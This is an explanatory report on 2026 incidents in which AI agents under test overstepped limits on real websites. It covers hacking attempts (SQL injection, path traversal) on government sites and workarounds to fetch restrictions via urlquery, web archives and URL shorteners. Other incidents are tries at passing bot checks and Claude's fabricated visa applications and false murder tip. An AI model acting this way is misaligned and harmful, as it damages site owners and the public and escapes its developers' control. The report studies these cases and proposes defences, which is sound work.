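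On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but kept the report itself secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place".

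Nobody outside government can check Marles's claim. It is also hard to reconcile with the public evidence, because Services Australia appears to have missed an agent running commands on its server. Marles may have been thinking mainly of ASD, whose specialists could be excellent and still be unable to watch every department's website.

Accepting Recommendation 3 commits the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The review also proposes AI training for staff, stronger basic defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. Under one proposal that does have a deadline, agencies responsible for national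 crisis plans should report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

Putting fewer systems on the internet would probably help most against both accidents and attacks, because agents can't break into systems they can't reach. For sites that have to be public, such as a statistics service, it is better to keep the published figures on a separate server from internal files and passwords, so that a break-in exposes little.

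### Who would handle the next notice

ASD's cyber centre, which helps agencies respond to incidents, has published an alert on the *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. In its guidance on *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, the centre tells organisations to make a named executive accountable for AI risks and to accept brief outages so that they can fix flaws sooner. Several government websites had such outages in October, when agencies took them down for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

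The National Cyber Security Coordinator brings departments together during a major incident, but can only do so after hearing about it. The AI Safety Institute has the most relevant expertise on the models. Ayres and Charlton gave it the job of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. Both the Coordinator and the institute heard about the Medicare breach late.

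The review's terms covered escalation, but press accounts of the recommendations mention no new rule about who must be told about a developer's notice or how quickly, and no change to the inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. An agency could fix much of this without legislation by sending any message from an AI developer straight to its round-the-clock security centre, with a copy to ASD and the AI Safety Institute.

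Arrangements with developers also remain largely voluntary. OpenAI has offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund. It has also set up an Australian taskforce, separate from the government's, which it expects to finish work by the end of the year. These measures may be useful, but they don't oblige OpenAI to report the next incident within a set time.

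### The law planned for 2027

The government was planning an AI law before it knew about the breach. In *AI in Australia's interests* (July 2026), Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* describes a planned law on data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creative workers. The Office of AI would draft it for parliament in early 2027.

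The breach made safety a much larger part of the plan. In November Albanese announced mandatory protections and a regulator able to impose "significant penalties". The rules would apply to every frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models, that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

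Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, lists six duties under consideration. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

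Albanese defends the law by arguing that the Medicare breach did little direct harm but a similar failure elsewhere could do much more. This is a good argument. The agent was looking for drug-spending figures, but OpenAI's controls in June would not have made it any safer on a system that held patient records.

A reporter asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed rules, and he did not answer directly. The duty to maintain controls at every stage looks the most relevant, because the agent was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it. Independent evaluations might not have covered it either, unless the AI Safety Institute, which is to carry them out, can test models that stay inside the company.

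A duty to notify quickly would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email, but not the time it took to find the breach.

The effect of a reporting deadline would also depend on what counts as an incident. OpenAI says the AIHW activity fell below its disclosure thresholds because the access seemed consistent with public use. It hasn't published those thresholds. A company that sets its own threshold can meet a strict deadline without ever reporting a failed break-in. Recommendation 4 suggests a solution, since it calls for the government to support timely reporting of near misses as well as incidents.

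### Objections, and the problem of punishing those who report

Most objections so far concern whether the plan would work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate serious incidents. The review raised a similar concern and asked the AI Safety Institute to consider what capacity it needs. A regulator without such people would have to rely on developers' own accounts, much as Services Australia did in September.

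Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as trying to punish poor safety without discouraging investment, and the review recommends that the government attract frontier companies' research and safety work to Australia. Press accounts of the announcement mention no objection from opposition parties or the large developers, though that may change once a bill sets a reporting deadline and a maximum fine.

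OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, the Guardian reports. Hacking offences usually apply to people who meant to get into a system, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant to. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to rule out the defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under Recommendation 8, officials would therefore consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

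The offence would focus on how carefully the company controlled its models rather than what it intended, which suits accidents of this kind. But it could also discourage companies from reporting them, because a developer that found a breach through its own records, as OpenAI did, might be reporting its own crime to the government.

Recommendation 4 addresses this by proposing protections for developers that come forward, modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information that an organisation volunteers about a cyber incident. The two recommendations can work together if companies that report within days get more protection than those that wait a month. Protection that is too broad could let a careless developer escape punishment just by reporting. But if it is too narrow, company lawyers will want to read every notice before it goes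 out, which could slow reporting further. OpenAI's notice took 29 days with no such law in place.

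## Agent traffic that outside researchers found on US and Canadian government websites

Outside researchers told the US Department of Education and the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to hack their websites. They were from Transluce, a non-profit lab, and partners including MIT and the security company Corridor. They relied on the records of two public web services that the agents had used as go-betweens, and had no transcripts from developers or server logs from governments.

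### Two services that kept copies

People use urlquery.net to check suspicious links without opening them on their own computers. When someone submits a link, urlquery opens it in its own browser and publishes a report with the page's title, a screenshot and the web addresses the browser contacted.

The agents used urlquery to fetch data because their own tool for downloading pages lacked some of a browser's abilities, such as running the small programs that many statistics sites use to display figures. *Rogue Agents Investigation*, by Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) of the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, describes the method. An agent wrote a program to request data from a statistics site and put the program in a link to httpbin, a testing service that turns the contents of such a link into a web page. The agent then submitted the link to urlquery, whose browser opened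 the page and ran the program. The program fetched the data and wrote it into the page's title, which the agent could read in urlquery's report.

The statistics site's log would show a visit from urlquery and nothing about the agent, but the agent's program remained in the public report. Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, similarly stored each page an agent requested, along with the address and time.

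Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) went through urlquery's reports first. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published on 23 September, they identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. The earliest case they are fairly sure of dates from 6 March, when an agent tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a plain request failed, it tried a service that extracts the text of web pages, and finally it put a small program inside a web address. Thousands of scans used the same method from mid-April. The latest similar activity dates from 16 September, almost two months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

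The evidence from November is weaker. A person or program used urlquery to look up theme park and Thai government statistics, but by simpler methods. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned over one or more training runs, progressing from looking things up to getting around limits and then to trying to break in. They say the evidence fits this account but does not prove it. The account is plausible because training that rewards a model for finding an answer can also reward whatever shortcut it took. But the same pattern would appear if a developer had given later models harder questions, and the agents in November may have been different ones.

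### Five hacking attempts

The urlquery reports contained three hacking attempts. When the researchers searched Arquivo.pt as well, they found two more, both on national government sites.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Service used | Link to OpenAI, according to Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | urlquery.net | No direct link |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | urlquery.net | Linked to agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |
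| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Arquivo.pt | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Arquivo.pt | Agents appear to be OpenAI's |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | urlquery.net | Linked to agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |

All five targets publish information, and the agents seem to have been looking for facts. At the University of New Mexico, they tried SQL injection and path traversal (requesting files outside the folder a server is supposed to share). In the three urlquery cases, Cable and colleagues found that the agents turned to hacking after ordinary methods had failed, made only a few attempts and apparently did not succeed.

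### 200,000 requests for eight figures

The agents at the Department of Education's civil rights statistics site appear to have been working on a question from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that Google published to measure how well agents find obscure information on the web. The question is about school counsellors and racial bullying in four states in the 2017–18 school year, and answering it requires two figures for each state.

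The agents first had to learn the site's code numbers for years, measures and states. Cable and colleagues found that the agents often tried the numbers in order, which takes many requests. Many copies of the model were probably also working on the same question, since developers commonly have a model attempt a training question many times. Even so, 200,000 requests in a day is more than two a second, all for figures that anyone can get from the site.

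In the 40 seconds before the SQL injection, the agents tried odd state numbers, left the state blank, and tried several ways of putting two states into one request. Cable and colleagues think one of these requests may have been a test of how the site handled unexpected input. A milder explanation is that the agents were trying to get data for every state at once. Some statistics services use a number such as 0 or 99 to mean "all", and the injection would also have returned every state.

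Even if that explanation is right, the last request was different from the others. A data service may well accept two states at a time, but none offers an always-true condition as a way to request everything. Such a condition works only if the site has a security flaw. The agents also did not need it, because they had already found the codes for all four states and could request them one by one.

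### Divorce records from 1905 to 1911

Library and Archives Canada is the federal agency that keeps the country's historical records. On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to the agency's collection search for information on Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack payloads, text written to expose or exploit a flaw. According to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026), they probed the search parameters, the parts of a web address that specify what to look for.

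The attempts appear to have failed. The traffic was much lighter than what the Department of Education received, and it probably did not strain the server. But thirteen payloads are too many to be a stray guess. The information the agents were looking for was more than a century old and public.

### Other federal and state sites

Agents also probed the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They targeted state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. Cable and colleagues describe this activity as aggressive but short of hacking.

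The agents presumably visited these sites because governments publish a lot of detailed data that is available nowhere else. A developer that trains models on obscure factual questions should therefore expect the models to visit government sites constantly. If even a tiny share of those visits go wrong, agencies will regularly see such incidents.

### Who ran the agents

The benchmark question shows what the agents were doing but not who ran them. Google published DeepSearchQA on Hugging Face, where any developer can download it, so its use does not establish that Google ran the agents. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) nevertheless says the evidence points to "rogue Google and OpenAI agents".

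The match is better evidence that this was an accident. Old figures on school counsellors would be of little use to an attacker, but a developer would want this sort of question for testing a research agent. So the fix mainly has to come from whoever was training or testing the model.

The tag beginning "oai", which appeared on more than 10,000 of the requests, points more directly to OpenAI. About 99.6% of the tagged requests combined the year, measure and state codes needed for the benchmark question, so the tag is clearly linked to that question. Most of the 200,000 requests did not have this tag.

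The tag seems to have been a way to get a current copy of a page. In the example that Cable and colleagues link to, the digits after "oai" give the time to a fraction of a second, and the archive saved the page 17 seconds after that time. A number that never repeats makes each address look new, which can stop a service from returning an old copy. The agent probably invented the tag as it worked, so the tag is weaker evidence than an identifier attached by OpenAI would be.

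OpenAI is the most likely source of the traffic. Anyone could have typed the letters "OAI", and libraries also use them for the Open Archives Initiative, a standard for sharing catalogue records. But school statistics don't call for a library standard, and an impostor had little reason to frame OpenAI in June, when the public didn't know about such agents.

The remaining evidence is that the agents on urlquery resembled those on the German wiki. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective had already published traces of the wiki agents (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI later confirmed that those agents were its own. Transluce found that the urlquery agents sought many of the same data sources and that traffic from both groups collapsed on the same day. Two unrelated companies are unlikely to have stopped at the same time, so the timing is strong evidence that at least part of the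 urlquery traffic came from OpenAI.

As evidence of a possible link between OpenAI and the activity at Library and Archives Canada, Cable and colleagues cite the use of Arquivo.pt, the aggressive search for obscure facts, the probing for flaws and the dates. One of those dates, 28 May, is also the day agents attacked Data USA, which the researchers do link to OpenAI. They were right not to name OpenAI with confidence in the Canadian case, because any capable agent might discover that a web archive will fetch pages for it. Riehl (2026), in *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, notes that Google, Anthropic and Meta have also said that agents running on their models carried out cyberattacks.

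### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI could probably settle the question by searching its transcripts from the relevant days for the two sites' web addresses. It has replied publicly but has not reported doing such a search.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that Transluce announced the attempt on the Department of Education the same day, and that OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report. OpenAI had by then been searching its own records for two months, and had either not yet found the attempt or not thought it worth disclosing. The second is quite possible, since OpenAI later said that activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its disclosure thresholds.

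OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research on public web pages, including government sites that its agents treated as authoritative. It was notifying organisations when it identified a possible effect on their systems, and said a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident. It may only concern a weakness that the organisation wants to fix. This policy is sensible because it lets a company send a warning without first deciding how serious the event was. But it makes the silence about the Department of Education harder to explain, since such a notice could cover a failed injection.

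OpenAI said it was aware of reports that its models had attempted to access "publicly available information" on Canadian government websites. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) adds that the company was reviewing the findings and had given an initial briefing to the officials conducting the Canadian government's own review. In its reply, OpenAI neither accepted nor denied responsibility, and it did not address how the agents tried to get the information. Even if divorce records are public, that does not authorise anyone to test the search page for flaws.

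### How quickly the governments answered

Transluce told the Department of Education about the attempt on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. Canada heard about the requests to its archive on 28 September, 123 days after the first and 111 days after the last.

Both governments responded quickly. The US Department of Education answered reporters the same day. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a statement on Tuesday 29 September, a day before Transluce published its report. In Australia, OpenAI's email took nine days to reach national officials.

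One reason for the difference is that Transluce alerted the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a national body with the expertise to understand such a report, while OpenAI had emailed one agency's inbox for tips about vulnerabilities. Press coverage probably helped too. The New York Times was reporting on the Department of Education's case the day the department heard of it, which gave its press office a reason to find someone who could answer.

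### What "no impact" and "no compromise" establish

After its website received 200,000 requests in one day, the Department of Education said its "system operations reviews" had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". At a minimum, this means the site kept running and nobody had noticed damage to the data.

The statement is less informative about whether anyone read data they shouldn't have. Copying a database doesn't change it, so a department could have data stolen and still find its website and databases intact and working. To rule that out, staff would have to check which commands the database ran on 17 June and what data it returned. The department has not explained what its reviews covered, but the phrase "system operations" suggests that staff checked whether systems were working. Answering the same day also left little time for a more thorough review.

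Some independent evidence exists in this case because the archive, Arquivo.pt, stored the requests. Cable and colleagues judged that the injection had failed. Majid and colleagues separately examined the archived requests and found attempts but no confirmed success. The department's answer is therefore consistent with the outside evidence on requests that went through Arquivo.pt, but the archive has no evidence about requests that took another route.

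Canada's statement is broader in that it also covers data theft. The Cyber Centre said there was "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time", and a compromise would normally include an intruder reading private files, not only damaging systems. This was an initial response, given one day after the government heard from Transluce. "No indication" can mean that investigators searched the right logs and found nothing, or that they had not yet found anything to search. The findings of the government's review would show which.

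Neither answer shows that the sites are secure, because the agents' probes were basic and a more sophisticated one may succeed. An agency that learns of a failed attempt should test the page the agents tried, as Services Australia eventually did with its Medicare portal.

The published statements also don't mention whether anyone noticed the agents at the time. According to Riehl, the Communications Security Establishment, the Cyber Centre's parent agency, said that such requests are routine on public government websites and don't in themselves indicate a successful incident. This is true, as automated tools test public websites all day, and no agency could investigate every attempt.

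But the resemblance to ordinary background noise is also a reason to take the case more seriously, because an agency that dismisses thirteen payloads from a developer's agent as noise will never contact the developer. An agency can do little about most of the strangers who scan its website, but a developer can stop its own model within minutes and change how it trains the next one.

OpenAI's statement about the SEC is more useful than either government's answer because it shows what the company claims to have checked. OpenAI said it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, no changes to data or systems, and no evidence of a compromise or vulnerability. But the company was reporting on its own model, and its early assurance about credentials in Australia turned out to be wrong. An agency would provide much better evidence if it reported on the same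 points from its own logs.

Agencies elsewhere can do some of this checking with little effort. Transluce has published its data on both services for download, so any government can search the files for its own web addresses. It can then look up the same times in its logs, where the visits should appear under the address of urlquery or the archive.

### Asymmetric Security's 55 websites

Over one weekend in late September, Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining public records of agent activity between March and September. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that Asymmetric Security's initial findings listed 55 targeted websites in the public and private sectors, including those of the FBI's crime data service, the CDC, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

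Most of the data the agents collected was public, so the number 55 mostly measures how widely they roamed and should not be read as 55 break-ins. Smalley noted on 1 October that no outside expert had confirmed the findings. Some of the findings are easy to check because the company's full report links to individual archived requests. The connection to OpenAI is harder to verify because Majid and colleagues set out to investigate activity that others had already reported as OpenAI's.

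The most significant discovery was that agents had reached staging sites, the copies of websites where staff test changes before publishing them. The agents requested data from staging sites at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Data USA and UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, and some requests succeeded. As far as Majid and colleagues know, all the data the agents obtained was already public. But a staging site may hold unreleased figures, and its owners may protect it less carefully because they don't expect visitors. An agency can address this risk by requiring a login or taking the staging site off the public internet.

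The agents also looked for files that can reveal how a website works. On Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, they requested a backup copy of a program. They also requested files from Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Such files sometimes contain passwords. The researchers found no sign that the agents obtained the files.

### What the public records miss

Transluce and Asymmetric Security could study only the activity that was publicly visible on the two services and the wiki. Urlquery also allows private scans, and Cable and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a hacking attempt succeeded through a private scan or without urlquery. Majid and colleagues found that agents had tried to open accounts with scanning services, browser platforms and disposable email providers. According to Smalley, the scanning accounts could unlock more features. An agent with an account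 might therefore have done things that left no public record.

Majid and colleagues report that some tactics left records "erased or inaccessible", and conclude that public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of the company, told the Financial Times that the agents may have deliberately used these tools to hide their activity.

The agents may have hidden their messages on purpose, but the evidence for this is thin. In one case where the cause of a deletion is known, an administrator of the German wiki removed a message in which an agent had asked for Australian health figures. An agent may also choose a disposable mailbox because it is the quickest way to receive a confirmation email, and the messages then disappear without anyone meaning to hide them. The agents' transcripts would be much better evidence of intent, though a model's written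 reasoning can also mislead, as Anthropic found with its own July incidents.

There is good evidence that one known attempt at the Department of Education failed, but almost no evidence about what else the agents may have tried there. In the Canadian case, the researchers don't know whose agents they were, so they can't tell which company's private records might fill the gaps in the evidence. The archive's own server logs would help, because they don't depend on the route the agents took.

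### Other developers' models

Transluce found more cases in October, some of them not connected to OpenAI. A 14 October report on its *Incident Investigations* page covers five models: MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes GLM, are Chinese companies, and Grok comes from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. During benchmark runs, the models tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The researchers did not establish that any of them succeeded.

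Bot checks exist to keep automated visitors out, so an agent that tries to get past one is more clearly acting against the website owner's wishes than an agent that sends too many requests to an open data service. The report came five days after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites, so by mid-October an agency that found a suspicious agent in its logs could no longer assume it was OpenAI's.

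In two other October cases, Transluce could not identify the model or the operator. One involved searches of five historical newspaper archives through urlquery. In the other, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. One agent split its code across 42 web addresses.

Even the EPA report's summary names the models but not who ran them. This is a particular problem with MiniMax and GLM, because both developers have released models that anyone can download and run. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls any transcripts, so an agency that traced a visit to such a model might find that its developer had no record of the visit.

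## Claude's visa applications and false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and other internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and officials soon identified two of them. Claude had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department and a false tip about a murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. In both cases it filled in and submitted a form that anyone can use, without breaking into anything.

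### Four kinds of unintended action

Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories. In the most alarming one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, much as OpenAI's agent did at Australia's Medicare portal. In the others, Claude submitted a sensitive form, accessed data behind an access token or a fee, or used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

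A link-shortening service replaces a long web address with a short one that forwards to the same page. Saxton (2026) explains in *The limits of Claude's web access* that before Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, opens a page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic, which checks the name against a list of blocked sites. A short address contains the shortening service's name, so it could pass such a check unless the tool also looked at where the address led. The limits in Anthropic's internal tests may work differently.

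Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The word describes the tokens, fees and tool limits well, since these are all restrictions, but it fits only one of the two known form cases.

Anthropic did not name any of the organisations because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that some of them had also asked not to be named. The security reason is a good one for a server that runs strangers' commands, but a public form has no hidden flaw to expose. Withholding the names also means that an agency running the same software as one of the organisations can't learn from the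 disclosure that it may have the same flaw.

### Twenty visa applications

In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a State Department official said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted one application for a non-immigrant visa in May and 19 more in August. These visas are for temporary stays, such as holidays or study. The model used the form on the department's public website. Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October. The official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems.

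Developers often build practice copies of websites so that an agent can work through a form without sending anything to the real owner. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Claude submitted incomplete visa applications after its practice environments failed to load. The agent presumably went to the real website to continue its task. Fortune describes what is probably the same case, reporting that the model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submission.

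This is an example of what Anthropic calls persistence, though the agent did little wrong until the last step. A person whose practice copy of a form was missing might also open the real form and read through it. The harm came from the final click, which submitted the exercise to the US government as a real application. Anthropic could have prevented this by setting the task to end if the practice copy failed to load.

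The department processed none of the applications, which is reassuring, but vigilance may have had little to do with it. Applicants for such a visa normally have to attend an interview at an embassy or consulate, which an AI agent can't do, so the applications would probably have gone no further even if staff had thought they were real. The May application had been with the department for more than four months when Anthropic reported it.

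The department would also want to know whether Claude invented the applicants or used real people's details. Staff can simply delete the records of invented applicants, but a false application in a real person's name could cause that person trouble later, because a visa officer can compare a new application with what is already on file.

### A tip about an unsolved murder

The Philadelphia police launched PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com to gather tips about open homicide cases (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the site's form. Anthropic had given the model randomly selected web pages and told it to make up example tasks for them and carry them out.

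According to Prokerala, Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank.

The exercise made an incident like this quite likely. The obvious example task for a page that collects tips is to send one, and Claude knew nothing about the murder, so it could only make one up. Claude should have stopped at that point. But the designers had given it random pages, a live connection and an instruction to act, and sooner or later a random page will have a form where a false answer matters. They could have let Claude read the pages without letting it send anything.

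Nothing had blocked Claude on the police website, so persistence doesn't explain this case. Anthropic told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Training that teaches a model to stop when it meets a restriction may do little to prevent cases like this one.

Unlike the model that entered the Medicare portal, Haiku 4.5 was also a finished product, which Anthropic had released in October 2025.

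The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. It is unclear whether a filter or a person had marked it. The blank contact fields may have been part of the reason. If so, a real tip from a frightened witness who left the same fields blank might also be marked as spam.

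### Why no alarm went off

Intrusion alarms respond to signs such as repeated failed logins, a database command where a number belongs, or a new file on a server. Claude instead entered ordinary text in fields meant for it. Both forms worked as their owners intended, so the security teams had no flaw to fix or stolen data to trace.

The harm from a false submission depends on what officials do with it. A detective who believed Claude's tip might have spent days looking for a person who didn't exist. If the case came to trial, a defence lawyer could reasonably ask why the police had never found the stranger an anonymous witness reported seeing nearby. The danger is greater when no person reviews a submission before it is acted on, as when an agency automatically pays a benefit based on an online claim.

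The number of submissions also matters. Twenty applications add little work for a department that issues millions of visas a year, but a single tip may be a large share of what the police hear about an old murder. Agents can also send far more than this. If they sent false reports to a tip line at a hundredth of the rate at which agents queried the US Department of Education's site in June, the police would have received 2,000 by the evening.

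False submissions are in one respect easier to deal with than break-ins, because the agency has the entire submission in its own records. Once Anthropic told the police about the tip, they could find it and see how the website had handled it. Services Australia could not so easily check OpenAI's account of what its agent had read. A notice about a false submission should therefore give the time, the form used and preferably the exact text, so that staff can find and remove every copy.

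Outside researchers would have been unlikely to find either case. Transluce could trace agents to the Department of Education only because the agents had gone through public services that kept copies. A form sent straight to the police leaves one record with the police and another with the developer.

### How Anthropic found the cases

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to a White House statement that called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It found them through a review of its models' activity that had begun in July, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

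The wider transcript search that Anthropic reported on 9 September covered many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as the environments in which its models practise tasks during training. Some of the false forms may well have been among those transcripts. But the company was looking for incidents as serious as the break-ins it already knew about, so a reviewer could reasonably read a visa application without flagging it.

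Anthropic's live monitoring had a similar emphasis. By the end of August, Anthropic had a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions as they happen, to block any attempt to probe aggressively or escape from a test environment. It also intervened when a model unexpectedly got internet access, and it alerted a person each time. Even if the classifier had been running in July, it would probably have let Haiku 4.5's tip through, because the model's task included working on web pages. It would have had a better chance of stopping the visa applications, because the model was supposed to be using a practice copy but had reached the live site.

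A cruder rule might have caught both the visa applications and the false police tip. Browsers generally use GET requests to read pages and POST requests to send completed forms. A developer could hold every POST request to an outside website until a person approves it. Some statistics sites also use POST for harmless queries, so the rule would cause false alarms, but staff could approve those sites in advance.

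### Checks on public forms

Agencies can add checks of their own, though each would also fall on people with honest business.

Identity proofing requires applicants to show who they are before a form goes through, for example by photographing a passport. It might have stopped the visa applications, although an agent could try to upload a fake image. The burden would be small for most applicants, who need a passport to travel anyway, and larger for those with an old phone or a poor connection. But the interview already establishes who the applicant is, so an earlier check would mainly save staff from sorting out false applications, and twenty of those in five months hardly justify it.

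Identity proofing would harm a murder tip line because witnesses who fear the killer may be willing to speak only anonymously. Police who demanded a passport would probably lose many more true tips than false ones.

Rate limits cap the number of forms that one visitor can send in a given time. A limit would not have helped in Philadelphia, where Claude sent only one form. The August applications averaged about two every three days, so a limit would have caught them only if they had arrived in a burst. Limits usually work by network address, so people at a library, or clients of a charity that helps with applications, could lock one another out. A generous limit is still worth having because it would stop thousands of forms from arriving in an hour and would rarely inconvenience anyone.

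Many websites already use bot checks. In two days of informal tests in September, Saxton found that the Financial Times, The Economist and Quora challenged both Claude and an ordinary script. The tests involved reading pages, and an agent that controls a real browser has a better chance of getting through. Other developers' models have already tried to pass such checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The checks also take up people's time and frustrate them, especially when someone with poor eyesight has to solve a picture puzzle. A witness who was already unsure about coming forward might give up.

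Declared agent identity would burden the public least, because people who fill in their own forms would notice no difference. With each request, an agent declares that it is an AI agent and names the company responsible, ideally with a cryptographic signature to prevent forgery. The website can then refuse the form or set it aside for a member of staff.

A website that refused every agent that identified itself would shut out people who want an agent to fill in a form for them, perhaps because a disability makes long forms difficult. It would also give operators a reason to stop identifying their agents. Saxton found that CNN's website refused a request labelled as coming from Claude but sent a normal page in reply to an ordinary request, so an agent could get the page by dropping the label.

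A narrower label, used only for developers' own tests, would avoid most of these problems. It would mark the traffic as a test, so an agency could discard any form that carried it without losing a real tip about a murder. The label would not protect against deliberate abuse, because an attacker would leave it off. But the Philadelphia and State Department cases were accidents, and the company responsible would presumably have agreed to use the label.

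### Minimal impact and a long delay

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". This seems right for the two known forms, since nobody received a visa and no detective followed a false lead.

The Philadelphia police were less forgiving, saying in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police also complained that Anthropic took months to tell them about the tip.

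| Submission | Date sent | Anthropic found it | Agency told | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | More than four months |
| Police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |

If "late September" means the 21st or later, Anthropic took between 65 and 74 days to discover the tip and another 7 to 16 days to tell the police. So for most of the delay, the company didn't know what its model had done. The police can fairly object to that as well, because Anthropic had the transcript all along and hadn't examined it for this sort of behaviour.

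Anthropic's delay of a week or two after the discovery is harder to excuse. In July it took no more than three days to notify the companies its models had broken into, and a false tip needs less explanation than a break-in. Anthropic told the two agencies on the two days before the report came out, so it may have held back its notices until the report was nearly ready.

Anthropic also couldn't have been sure that the impact was minimal until it asked, because its transcript showed that Claude had sent the tip but not that the tip had been marked as spam in the police website's records. If the tip had reached a detective, each week that Anthropic delayed telling the police would have wasted more of the investigation's time. A developer that finds a false submission should therefore report it within days, even if it expects that no harm was done.

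The news reached senior officials faster than in Australia, where OpenAI had written only to the agencies concerned. Anthropic briefed the White House directly, which issued its statement by the evening of 9 October, a day after the State Department heard the news.

### Turning off the internet

Сизов reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. This is much stronger than adding another filter, because an agent without a connection can't submit anything. It would have prevented the visa applications, but it would have prevented the police tip only if making up tasks for random web pages counts as an evaluation. Anthropic's disclosure covers "evaluations and internal use", and that work could be either.

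The suspension makes Anthropic rely more on practice copies of websites, which is awkward because the visa applications followed a failure of those copies. But without a live connection, the agent cannot reach the real website when a copy fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that the company had revised its evaluation process.

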